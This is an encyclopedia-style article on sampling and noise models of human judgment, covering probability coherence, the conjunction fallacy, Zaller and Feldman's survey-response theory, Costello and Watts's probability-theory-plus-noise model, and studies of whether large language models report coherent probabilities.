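# Sampling and noise models of judgment in people and language models

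## Incoherent answers and what might lie behind them

Sampling and noise models of judgment are theories of how people answer when asked for an opinion or a probability. They start from the observations that people often answer the same survey question differently on different days, and that their probability estimates for related events often break the rules of probability theory. According to a sampling model, a person builds each answer from a few items that happen to come to mind, so stable attitudes or probabilities could lie behind unstable answers. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed such an account of survey answers in 1992. The two main formal versions for probability estimates are the probability-theory-plus-noise model and the Bayesian sampler. Researchers have since put similar questions to large language models, because the probabilities these models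 report can also break the rules.

A person estimating the weather on a day picked at random from next year might put the chance of rain at 50%, the chance of cold at 30%, the chance of both at 40%, and the chance of at least one at 60%. These estimates can't all be right, because every cold, rainy day is also a cold day, so the chance of both can't be higher than the chance of cold. The four answers aren't enough to tell whether her beliefs about the weather are inconsistent or whether they are consistent and she reports them badly.

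Estimates like hers are common. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, analysed the answers of 83 people who had judged 12 pairs of weather events, such as "cloudy" and "cold", for a random day in Ireland. In 49% of cases the person judged "A and B" more likely than at least one of its parts, and in 51% the person judged "A or B" less likely than at least one of them. About half of the participants gave a probability and the rest gave a number of days out of 100, but the response format made little difference.

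### Coherence

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability, so that the probabilities of logically related events fit together. The rules that matter most here are these:

- Complement rule: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Conjunction rule: P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) and no greater than P(B).
- Disjunction rule: P(A or B) is no less than P(A) and no less than P(B).
- Addition rule: P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

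Counting days shows why the addition rule holds. Adding the number of rainy days in a year to the number of cold days counts each day that is both rainy and cold twice. Adding the number of days that are rainy or cold to the number that are both gives the same total, because it also counts those days twice. The woman's single-event estimates add up to 80 points and her two combined estimates to 100, so she breaks the rule by 20 points. Researchers usually write the rule as the probability identity P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0, and her estimates give −0.20 instead of zero.

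The conjunction rule holds whether or not the events influence each other, because days that are both rainy and cold cannot outnumber rainy days or cold days. *Probability errors in adults’ and children’s decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) justifies the rule by saying that one finds P(A and B) by multiplying P(A) by P(B). That calculation works for the paper's example of drawing a red queen from a pack of cards, where colour and rank are independent, but it would fail for rain and cold in most places.

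Coherence is a weaker requirement than accuracy. Someone who gives a fair coin a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of tails is wrong but coherent, as Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. Researchers can also test coherence without knowing the correct probabilities. For example, judging rain and snow in London to be more likely than rain is an error whatever the weather there is like (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*).

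The classical reason to want coherence is that someone who bets on incoherent probabilities can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose the woman will buy or sell, at prices set by her own probabilities, tickets that pay £1 if an event happens. A bookmaker sells her a "rain and cold" ticket for 40p and buys a "cold" ticket from her for 30p. She loses 10p if the day is cold and rainy, because the payouts cancel, or if it is warm, because neither ticket pays. If it is cold and dry, she also owes the bookmaker £1 and loses £1.10 in total. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, cite this kind of sure loss as a reason to test AI systems whose probabilities feed automatic decisions, since an incoherent system may act differently depending on whether a question is phrased positively or negatively.

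### The Linda problem

The best-known violation of the rules of probability comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, a 31-year-old woman who is single, outspoken and very bright. As a student, she studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Judging a conjunction more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

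The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked 119 others to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which makes that reading less likely, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. The rate fell further, to 57%, when they made explicit in the single statement that Linda might or might not be a feminist, and to 56% when people had to choose which statement to bet on for a prize of $10. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the rate was 36%. The format of the question also matters. For problems of this type, Marshall and Meins cite previously reported rates of 70% when people rated likelihood from 0 to 100 and 22% when they estimated how many of 100 such people fit each description.

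Tversky and Kahneman attributed the fallacy to a mental shortcut, the representativeness heuristic. People judge how well Linda matches the typical member of a group, and she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Adding a detail can increase resemblance but not probability. In another of their tests, 65% of 58 students found an argument from resemblance more convincing than one from class inclusion. On their view, the answers need not reflect any coherent set of underlying probabilities.

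### Samples and readouts

Sampling models assume that a coherent set of probabilities lies behind people's incoherent answers. The latent distribution is the unobserved set of probabilities, or of considerations for and against something, from which a person's answers are supposed to come. The readout is the whole process that turns this distribution into a particular answer. In these models, a person can't observe the latent distribution directly and can only draw a sample, meaning a limited number of cases, from it. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) illustrate the idea in *The Bayesian Sampler* with a coconut shy at a village fair. To judge the chance of knocking a coconut off its stick, a visitor can recall earlier throws or imagine new ones, and then compare the hits with the misses.

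The weather estimates at the start could have arisen this way. Suppose the woman's latent distribution is the coherent one in the second column below, and that for each question she recalls a new set of ten days and counts those that fit.

| Event | Latent probability | Days in a fresh sample of ten | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50% | 5 | 50% |
| Cold | 40% | 3 | 30% |
| Rain and cold | 30% | 4 | 40% |
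| Rain or cold | 60% | 6 | 60% |

Two of the samples are off by a single day, which is ordinary luck, and the result is a conjunction fallacy. The count for "rain and cold" will exceed the count for "cold" about 24 times in 100 with these latent probabilities and samples of ten. If she had drawn ten days once and used them to answer all four questions, her numbers would have been coherent whichever days she drew. Zhu and colleagues think it unrealistic that people recall or simulate the same cases for every question, and conclude that a mind that works by sampling cannot in general be coherent. Larger samples would reduce the incoherence, but slowly. Jacob Bernoulli estimated that it takes more than 25,000 draws to have odds of 1,000 to 1 that an estimate is within two percentage points of the true probability.

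The readout also includes any step after the count. People often round their answers, and about 55% of those that Costello and Watts analysed were multiples of five. People may also hedge, since someone who has seen a single throw hit would be rash to put the chance of a hit at 100%. The Bayesian sampler moves estimates toward the middle of the scale for this reason.

### Random error and bias

Random error scatters answers around some value and averages out as the answers accumulate, while bias shifts the average itself and remains however many answers are collected. If the woman answered the question about cold a thousand times, each time only counting cases in a fresh sample of ten, her answers would average close to 40%. Her average for rain and cold would be close to 30%, and the averages of all four answers would be coherent. She would still commit the conjunction fallacy about 24%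 of the time, because a fallacy is a comparison between two single answers, so fallacies can be frequent even when there is no bias.

Averages are more informative, and for Linda they violate the conjunction rule. In a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked different groups how many of 100 people like Linda fit a description. The mean was 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for people who were both bank tellers and feminists. If each participant's beliefs were coherent, their averages would be too, and with about 250 people in each group, errors that cancel out are very unlikely to have reversed the order. So there is a bias in the beliefs or in the readout. This bias does not affect every conjunction. For a second character, James, an artistic dropout, the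 mean was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for people who were both Republicans and artists, in the order the conjunction rule requires.

Sampling and noise models explain a bias of this sort by random error, which can systematically shift the average answer when it occurs inside a bounded or nonlinear process. For a long time psychologists instead took such a bias as evidence that people were not using probability theory. Random error seemed harmless by comparison; Costello and Watts quote the view that it would give "nothing more than error variance centered around a normative response".

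In the simplest case, errors that favour neither direction still shift the average answer because the scale has ends. If someone's latent probability is 5% and they err by ten points, upward or downward with equal chance, they report 15% half the time. The other half, they can't report −5%, so they report 0%, and their average answer is 7.5%. The same errors cancel at 50%, and at 95% they lower the average to 92.5%.

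A curved scale has the same effect without any cut-off. Suppose the error is added to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which stretches out the regions near 0% and 100%. Shifting a latent probability of 10% up or down by one unit on that scale gives 23.2% or 3.9%, which average 13.6%.

Costello and Watts attribute the error to how people read their memories. If 10 of the 100 days a person remembers were cold and rainy, and she has a one in ten chance of misreading each memory, she will on average correctly count nine of the 10 and wrongly count nine of the other 90. Her average answer will be 18% rather than 10%, even though her memories are accurate and she is equally likely to misread each one.

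A biased average therefore does not prove that the underlying beliefs are incoherent. As Costello and Watts put it, "biases do not imply heuristics". But misreading at a fixed rate moves all the averages toward the middle without changing their order, so it cannot by itself make the average for feminist bank tellers higher than the average for bank tellers.

### How a language model reports a probability

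A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for each possible next token from all the text so far. The temperature setting controls how it chooses among them. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable token. At 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same question can yield "0.3" on one run and "0.4" on the next. Zhu and Griffiths used this variation when they asked four models from 2023 about 24 pairs of events, such as "rainy" and "cold". They asked each question five times and treated the differences as the counterpart of a person's changing answers. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. In Potash's tests of seven models (*Latent Coherence*, 2026), the reasoning averaged from 400 to 16,900 tokens per answer, so there are many points where a chance choice of word could affect the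 final number.

The probability a language model gives to a token can differ from the probability it states in text. A researcher can ask a yes/no question and read off the model's probability for "yes" as its first token, or can ask the model to write down a number. Li and colleagues did both with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. They used 160 texts, each of which fitted exactly one of three labels, and asked for each label whether it was the right one and whether it was not. The two probabilities should sum to one. The sums of the first-token probabilities were off by 0.293 on average and mostly below one, so that in 196 of 480 pairs the model in effect answered "no" to both a statement and its negation. The sums of the stated probabilities were off by 0.122 on average, and their mean was slightly above one. At least part of the incoherence therefore depends on how the probability is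 obtained. Run-to-run noise doesn't explain the incoherence of the first-token probabilities, since repeating a question changed them by only 0.005 on average.

Answers also vary with the wording of a question. Potash asked some questions in three phrasings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that", to separate this variation from the incoherence that remains after averaging across phrasings. Models also differ in which rules they break. Imannezhad and colleagues had GPT-5 answer an election survey as 553 simulated participants. Its answers satisfied the complement rule almost perfectly, but 18.8% of its conjunction judgments showed the conjunction fallacy, compared with 58.5% for the human participants.

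The hypothesis is that the incoherent probabilities people and language models report are noisy, limited readouts of coherent latent distributions. In this general form, it is almost impossible to refute, because some readout could turn any coherent distribution into any set of answers. It becomes testable only when a theory specifies the readout in advance, including the sample size and the errors, and so rules out some patterns of incoherence. For language models, temperature controls the random draw of words, and treating this as a draw of remembered or imagined cases requires a separate argument.

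## Survey answers as samples of considerations

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) applied the idea of sampling to political opinions, where respondents give a position rather than a probability. They wanted to explain two anomalies in opinion research: people's answers change from one interview to the next, and also when the questionnaire changes.

The National Election Studies (NES), an American academic survey programme, interviewed about 830 people in January 1980 and again in June. One question was whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia. With the answers grouped as "cooperate", "middle", "tougher" and "unsure", 50% of people gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. About 13% moved from "cooperate" to "tougher" or the reverse. On a question about government services, 49% gave the same answer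 both times. Surveys with three or more interviews suggest that almost all such change is random and that few people are steadily changing their minds.

Earlier questions in a survey can affect answers just as much. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States. Interviewers first asked another group whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% of that group were then willing to admit communist reporters.

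Political scientists already had two explanations for the instability. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on the issues and politely pick an answer almost at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people do have stable "true attitudes", which vague questions measure with error. Zaller and Feldman objected that nobody had explained what this error consists of, though it makes up half or more of the variance in answers to typical questions. They took their alternative from long interviews that Jennifer Hochschild had held with 28 people. One of them, Vincent Sartori, couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought most rich people undeserving, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work. Sartori had opinions, but they conflicted, so a clearer question wouldn't have settled the matter.

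### The three axioms

Each of Sartori's reasons is what Zaller and Feldman call a consideration, meaning any reason that could lead a person to decide an issue one way or the other. Their model has three axioms:

- Ambivalence axiom: most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- Response axiom: people answer a survey question by averaging across the considerations that are salient to them at that moment.
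- Accessibility axiom: chance plays a part in which considerations become salient, and those a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to come up.

The latent distribution here is the whole mix of considerations in a person's memory, and the readout is the process of drawing some of them and averaging. The axioms do not specify how many are drawn. Someone who has thought hard about defence spending may average over many considerations, while someone hurrying through a questionnaire may answer from just one, such as "Pentagon waste".

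### How often two answers agree

Suppose 60% of a woman's considerations about a proposal favour it, and an interviewer asks her for a yes or a no. If she draws one consideration at random and answers accordingly, she says yes 60% of the time. In two separate interviews, the chance that she says yes both times is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance of two noes is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Her answers therefore agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% if she tossed a coin. If she draws three considerations and goes with the majority, she says yes when all three are favourable (0.6³ = 0.216) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which is about 65% of the time. Her answers in two interviews then agree 54% of the time.

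The table extends the calculation to larger samples and to a person with 80% favourable considerations. It treats each draw as independent.

| Considerations drawn | 60% favourable: says yes | 60% favourable: two answers agree | 80% favourable: says yes | 80% favourable: two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 65% | 54% | 90% | 81% |
| 9 | 73% | 61% | 98% | 96% |
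| 25 | 85% | 74% | over 99% | over 99% |

The woman's answers become more consistent only slowly as her samples grow, because her considerations are so evenly divided. The person with the 80:20 mix in Zaller and Feldman's example is more consistent after drawing one consideration than the woman is after drawing nine. Either could keep the same mix for years while their answers fluctuate around it.

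Repeated surveys find answers that fluctuate around a stable average, but Achen's theory also predicts this. Zaller and Feldman (1987) acknowledged in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* that the average of a person's considerations would be statistically indistinguishable from a true attitude measured with error.

The table also shows that the approval rate in a poll can differ from the share of people who are on balance positive. If everyone had the woman's 60:40 mix and drew one consideration, a poll would find 60% approval even though everyone was on balance positive. With 25 considerations each, the same population would produce 85% approval. Zaller and Feldman suggest that if 55% of Americans approve of the president's performance, then 55% are on balance positive about it, but that inference would fail for this population.

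### The 1987 pilot study

To observe considerations more directly, Zaller and Feldman used a pilot study that the NES ran by telephone in 1987, with 457 people in May and 360 in a second round in June. Interviewers asked whether the government should guarantee everyone a job and a good standard of living, whether it should provide fewer or more services, and whether it should make special efforts to help Black Americans. A random half of the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half heard each question but, before answering, had to say what came to mind about its main phrases, such as "letting each person get ahead on their own". Coders then recorded which side each remark favoured. About 75% of the remarks clearly favoured one side, and two coders disagreed in 10% to 15% of cases.

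Over the two interviews, between 63% and 71% of the stop-and-think group made at least one remark on each side, depending on the issue, compared with 26% to 42% of people who explained their answers afterwards. The extent of ambivalence is hard to judge from either range. People who have just given an answer will mostly mention reasons for it, while the stop-and-think questions raised both sides of the issue in turn and so may have drawn out reasons that respondents would not otherwise have weighed. In their 1987 report, Zaller and Feldman conceded that they couldn't distinguish people who were deeply torn from those who mentioned several ideas because an interviewer had invited them to talk.

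Conflict did go with instability. Zaller and Feldman scored the remarks each person made over both interviews by taking the difference between the numbers of liberal and conservative remarks and dividing it by the total, including ambivalent ones. A score of 0 means an even split and 1 means that every remark favoured the same side. If people average their considerations, those with an even split should repeat their answer half the time and those with one-sided remarks should always repeat it. The actual rates were as follows:

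| Issue | Explained afterwards: even split | Explained afterwards: one-sided | Stop and think: even split | Stop and think: one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantees | 50% | 91% | 63% | 88% |
| Government services | 59% | 87% | 54% | 73% |
| Help for Black Americans | 57% | 96% | 57% | 88% |

The evenly split groups were small (7 to 16 people each). Zaller and Feldman attribute the shortfall from 100% in the one-sided groups mainly to coding errors. A bigger problem is that the score partly depends on the outcome it is supposed to predict. Someone who says yes in May and no in June, and explains each answer when giving it, will produce remarks on both sides whatever caused the change. Remarks from a single interview avoid this problem, but they barely predicted whether a person's answer would change.

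Zaller and Feldman concluded that the important conflict occurs between interviews and that people are often unaware of it. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention education.

This explanation still treats survey answers as samples of considerations, but it drops the assumption that the considerations come to mind independently. If they did, a person with considerations on both sides would usually mention some from each in a single interview. If thinking about schools brings up more thoughts about schools and keeps bureaucracy out of mind, several considerations provide little more information than one, and the first row of the table of sample sizes describes the teacher best.

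In 1987, Zaller and Feldman leaned towards the view that a single dominant consideration decides most answers. They reasoned that if people average their considerations, the balance of someone's remarks in one interview should predict their answer in the other better than their yes or no does, because the balance also shows how one-sided they are. But the yes or no was the better predictor for all three issues. A fresh random draw of considerations at each interview wouldn't explain this, since the remarks would still reveal more about the person's mix of considerations than one answer could. A recurring consideration fits the result better, and the respondents who most often repeated the same concerns in both interviews all kept their answers. Zaller and Feldman called the evidence inconclusive, and the 1992 response axiom allows for one consideration or many.

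The results did not support the prediction that people who stop to think draw more considerations and so give steadier answers. Among the least politically informed, the correlation between the May and June answers on job guarantees was 0.45 for those who had to think first and 0.68 for those who answered straight away, and the other two issues showed the same pattern. The best informed showed no consistent gain from thinking first. However, the two groups aren't fully comparable, because only the group that answered straight away could say that they had no interest in the issue. Among the least informed, 38% of that group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those who had to think first, so the people in it who did give an opinion probably had firmer views.

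The failure may still be real, because in experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, asking people to explain their attitudes made their reports less reliable. Wilson argues that the request brings to mind too many arguments and too few feelings. If he is right, a person can draw more considerations than usual and still end up with a less representative sample.

### Noise and shifted samples

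The random error from sampling only a few considerations averages out over many interviews. But a question form that brings different considerations to mind shifts the average, because it changes the distribution the person draws from.

Larger samples can magnify this shift. Suppose 40% of the considerations that normally come to a man's mind about communist reporters are favourable. A preceding question about American reporters in Russia makes him think of fair treatment, which raises the share to 70%. If he draws one consideration, the preceding question raises his chance of saying yes from 40% to 70%. If he draws nine and follows the majority, it raises the chance from 27% to 90%.

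Ambivalent people should be the most susceptible to the influence of earlier questions, since someone whose considerations all favour the same answer will give that answer whichever of them come to mind. Zaller and Feldman cite a 1989 experiment by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues that supports this. Among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important, earlier questions moved answers by an average of 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defence spending. Earlier questions had no effect on other respondents.

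The interviewer can have a similar effect. In 1986, a *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among Black Americans at 37%, and a *Washington Post* poll soon afterwards put it at 23%. The *Post* had used Black interviewers, who told respondents that the study was about the attitudes of Black Americans. Zaller and Feldman think this brought different considerations to mind, though they recognise that some people misreport their attitudes to avoid embarrassment.

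Researchers can measure noise by asking the same people the same question again, and they can measure a shift by giving different forms of the question to random halves of a sample. They can't find the unshifted distribution this way, because every form of the question makes some considerations easier to recall than others. The same problem arises when researchers reword questions for language models.

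### Receive-Accept-Sample and belief sampling

In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller added an account of how considerations get into memory, the Receive-Accept-Sample model. People who pay more attention to politics are more likely to receive a political message, that is, to encounter and understand it. People accept a message they receive as a consideration unless it conflicts with their political leanings and they know enough to notice the conflict. When an interviewer asks a question, people sample the most accessible considerations and average them.

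Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, describes a man who wants government services but hates taxes. Around the April income tax deadline, he may tell an interviewer that the government should cut services. A few months later, just after a news report about teacher layoffs, he may say the opposite. Politically attentive people should give steadier answers because they can draw on more considerations and have rejected more of the other side's messages. They would be further down the table of sample sizes and closer to the 80% columns.

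Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski set out a related theory, the belief-sampling model, in 2000. Tourangeau and Rasinski had earlier divided answering a question into four steps: deciding what the issue is, searching memory, combining the results, and fitting the outcome to the available responses. In the belief-sampling model, the search turns up feelings, general values and earlier judgments as well as specific beliefs. The respondent rates each on a scale from unfavourable to favourable and averages the ratings.

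Zaller and Feldman, by contrast, only counted remarks for and against in their tests, and counting can give a different result from averaging. Suppose someone recalls two mild reasons for a proposal, worth +1 each, and one strong reason against it, worth −3. Most of the reasons favour the proposal, but their average value is about −0.33. When people average values, the noise in their answers falls with the square root of the number of considerations sampled. If the values have a standard deviation of two points on a seven-point scale, answers based on one consideration will have the same standard deviation, and answers based on four will have a standard deviation of one point.

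People may not need to sample if they already have an overall judgment. According to the psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park, people often update a judgment as information arrives and later recall only the result. Zaller and Feldman replied that researchers had found this for opinions about persons but not about policies, which are too numerous and obscure for most people to keep an up-to-date judgment of each. The belief-sampling model allows for both, because an earlier judgment can be one of the items that a person recalls. People's confidence and response speed may provide further evidence. In *The Construction of Attitudinal Judgments*, Koriat and Adiv (2011) tested a sampling model in which both reflect how a person constructs an attitude on the spot.

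### Stable considerations need not be coherent

Considerations do not have to be coherent, so these models explain unstable answers without implying that people have coherent beliefs. In the example above, 60% is the share of the woman's reasons that favour a proposal, not the probability she gives to an event, and the rules of probability do not limit which reasons a person may hold. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key reported that a sizable part of the American electorate wanted both stronger welfare protections and tax cuts, even if the cuts meant postponing important things. Zaller and Feldman regard both wishes as real, and either could be stable.

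Averaging doesn't guarantee that answers to related questions will be consistent either. A woman may think of hungry children when asked whether the government should guarantee everyone a good standard of living, and of the value of hard work when asked whether it should let people get ahead on their own. If she says yes to each question 70% of the time, more interviews won't make the two rates add up to 100%. If she were instead counting remembered days to estimate how often it is cold and how often it is both cold and rainy, her average answers would be consistent, because every cold and rainy day is also a cold day.

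Political consistency doesn't make people's views coherent. Zaller looked at the best-informed quarter of respondents in a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among those who wanted to pull out of Iraq, 63% also wanted government action on global warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. He sees no logical connection between the two issues and thinks people mostly take such combinations of views from party leaders.

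### Zaller's later revision

Twenty years after the book, Zaller still considered the Receive-Accept-Sample model sound but thought he had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. He cited the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that voters adopt their party leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Zaller also thought he had neglected opinions that leaders can't easily change and that polls may miss. For example, President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would vote him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls at the time showed no deep public commitment on the issue. The considerations that come up in an interview may therefore differ from the ones that decide a vote.

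In 1990 and 1992, the NES asked the same 1,352 people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from many fewer government services to many more. Only 22% chose the same point twice. Another 32% moved but stayed on the same side or near the middle, 17% switched sides, and 28% gave no opinion at least once. Some of this movement must be measurement error from the scale, since hardly anyone stores an attitude as a number from one to seven. But the best-informed people were considerably more stable, which a difficulty with the scale that affected everyone equally wouldn't explain. Zaller attributes much of the extra randomness among the less informed to unresolved ambivalence.

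Zaller's critics Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged each person's answers over many survey questions and found that attitudes then looked much more stable. Zaller accepted this result, but it doesn't settle whether the noise comes from vague questions or from small samples of considerations, because averaging reduces noise from either source. He didn't believe that he had "got to the bottom of it" with his own model, and he thought researchers were still a long way from knowing exactly what people mean by their answers.

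### Answers as speech acts

*How We Do Things with Surveys*, a 2025 working paper by the political scientists Neblo, Minozzi and Green, argues that people do more with their answers than report what is on their minds. The paper draws on speech-act theory, a branch of philosophy that studies how people use words to do things such as promise, greet or offend. It compares Zaller's model to an arcade claw game. Each type of prize stands for a possible answer, and the respondent's considerations determine how common each type is. The researcher operates the claw, and the respondent is only the machine. Neblo, Minozzi and Green instead see the respondent as a partner in a conversation, who may use her answer to support her party, present herself as a good citizen or make fun of the survey.

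The evidence in *How We Do Things with Surveys* comes from studies by other researchers. After Republican leaders criticised postal voting in 2020, some Republicans told interviewers they had voted in person when official records showed they had voted by mail. People with college degrees vote more often than others, but those who don't vote are also more likely than other nonvoters to claim that they did. Some respondents give absurd answers for fun, which makes conspiracy theories look more popular than they are.

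Errors like these tend to go in one direction, so they don't cancel out as small-sample noise does. They can also occur without a shift in what people remember, because someone can recall the right answer and choose to give another. The readout then includes a decision about what to communicate.

It is often hard to tell such a decision from sampling. Supporters of different parties disagree even about easily checked facts, and researchers can reduce the gap by rewarding accurate answers. Perhaps people knew the truth but answered in support of their party until the reward made honesty worthwhile. Or perhaps they sincerely built their answers from whatever came to mind, as in a sampling account, and the reward made them think of something other than their party. Both explanations predict that rewards will reduce the gap.

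Neblo and colleagues accept much of Zaller's model. They believe that reporting what is on one's mind is almost certainly the most important thing respondents do, and they treat his model as a special case that works when respondents share the researcher's aims. Their objection is strongest for questions that involve party or reputation, and weaker for questions such as the chance of rain, where respondents have little to gain by favoring either answer.

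## Probability theory plus noise

The proportions of different events in a person's memory are always coherent. The computer scientist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts built their model of probability judgment on this fact. In *Surprisingly Rational*, they assumed that all the incoherence in people's estimates comes from misreading some of the cases they count.

### Counting and misreading

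In this model, a person's memory stores episodes, such as days. Each episode has a mark for every event, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Combined events have their own marks, so a day has one mark for "sunny", another for "windy" and a third for "sunny and windy". To estimate how likely an event is, the person reads its marks, counts the 1s and divides by the number of episodes. The noise rate d is the chance of misreading a mark. It is the same for 1s and 0s and is less than one half.

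Suppose a man remembers 100 days, of which 30 were sunny, 40 were windy, 10 were both and 60 were at least one. His noise rate is 0.1. When he estimates the chance of sun, on average he correctly counts 27 of the 30 sunny days and wrongly counts 7 of the other 70 as sunny, so his average estimate is 34%.

In general, the true cases contribute (1 − d)P(A) to the average estimate and the misread non-cases contribute d(1 − P(A)), where P(A) is the proportion of episodes in memory that contain A. Adding the two gives:

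Expected estimate of A = (1 − 2d)P(A) + d

The same formula can also be written as 0.5 + (1 − 2d)(P(A) − 0.5), so noise multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2d. With d = 0.1 this factor is 0.8, and the man's estimate for sun is 16 points below one half instead of 20. When an event is rare, there are more 0s to misread as 1s than 1s to misread as 0s, so errors raise the estimate on average. They lower it when the event is common and balance out at 50%.

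| Event | Proportion in memory | Expected report |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (A) | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Windy (B) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Sunny and windy | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Sunny or windy | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sunny and not windy | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Windy and not sunny | 0.30 | 0.34 |

In later versions of the model, people read a random sample of episodes rather than all of them. This makes individual answers more variable but leaves the averages unchanged. Costello and Watts also came to treat memory as a process that can construct new episodes. This extends the model to future events, which people would judge by imagining possible outcomes and counting them. They use d for noise from many sources, of which misreading is the simplest to analyse.

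### Conservatism and sums that are too large

Psychologists call the tendency to avoid the ends of the probability scale conservatism. *Probability Theory Plus Noise* (Costello and Watts, 2018) cites studies in which people estimated how often events had occurred in a video game, how common various causes of death were, and how often a symbol had appeared in a sequence. In each case people overestimated rare events and underestimated common ones, as the formula predicts. Other researchers had already explained conservatism by random error. Costello and Watts added exact predictions about how the biases in different estimates combine.

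One of these predictions is that average estimates for the mutually exclusive parts of an event add up to more than the average estimate for the whole. In the example, a sunny or windy day can be sunny only, windy only, or both. The man's average reports for these three add up to 0.78, but his average report for "sunny or windy" is 0.58. The three estimates contribute 3d and the estimate for the whole contributes d, so the excess is 2d. With n mutually exclusive parts, it is (n − 1)d. People's estimates do show such an excess, known as subadditivity, and it grows with the number of parts.

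The excess disappears for an event and its complement. The man's reports for "sunny" and "not sunny" average 0.34 and 0.66, which add up to 1. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reviewed evidence for both patterns in 1994. They argued that subadditivity occurs because a detailed description draws attention to possibilities, and they added a separate principle for complementary pairs. In the noise model, both patterns follow from the same formula.

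### Identities that cancel the noise

The man's average reports are all biased, but they satisfy the addition rule exactly: 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.58 = 0. They violate other probability identities. The sunny days and the days that are windy but not sunny together make up the days that are sunny or windy, so P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) should also be zero, but his reports give 0.34 + 0.34 − 0.58 = 0.10.

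Substituting the formula into an identity multiplies the coherent part by 1 − 2d, which leaves it at zero, then adds d for each positive term and subtracts d for each negative one. The expected bias is therefore d times the surplus of positive terms over negative ones. This bias is zero for the addition identity, which has two terms of each sign, and d for the second identity, which has two positive terms and one negative. The rule holds for any pair of events, whether or not one makes the other more likely.

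Costello and Watts first tested the addition identity on the 83 people who had judged 12 pairs of weather events. Its average over 996 sets of answers was 0.007, despite the many fallacies in the same answers. People who committed more fallacies did not have averages further from zero. Individual sets of answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.27, so the answers agreed with probability theory only on average.

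Costello and Watts recruited 68 students for a second experiment and analysed the answers of 66. The students judged nine pairs of events, each combining "cold", "rainy" or "icy" with "windy", "cloudy" or "sunny". The table shows the eight identities that Costello and Watts calculated. The values in brackets are those expected in the example, where d is 0.1.

| Label | Identity | Expected value | Mean in the experiment |
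|---|---|---|---|
| X | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | −0.039 |
| Y | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 0.038 |
| Z1 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | d (0.10) | 0.254 |
| Z2 | P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | d (0.10) | 0.225 |
| Z3 | P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | d (0.10) | 0.265 |
| Z4 | P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | d (0.10) | 0.262 |
| Z5 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2d (0.20) | 0.487 |
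| Z6 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2d (0.20) | 0.527 |

Costello and Watts think heuristics can't easily explain this pattern. A heuristic might inflate one estimate and deflate another, but there is no obvious reason why the errors in four separate estimates should cancel. They don't think people know the identities. On their account, a person who counts cases follows the addition rule automatically, because the counts satisfy it. But some processes that involve no counting also satisfy the identities, so the cancellation alone doesn't show that people count.

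The eight results are also not fully independent, because any three algebraically independent identities among X, Y and Z1 to Z4 determine all the rest. For example, Z5 is the sum of Z1 and Z3, so if Z1 and Z3 each average about 0.25, Z5 must average about 0.5, however people arrive at their answers. The experiment therefore produced three findings: X was close to zero, Y was close to zero, and a bias of about 0.25 remained in the other identities.

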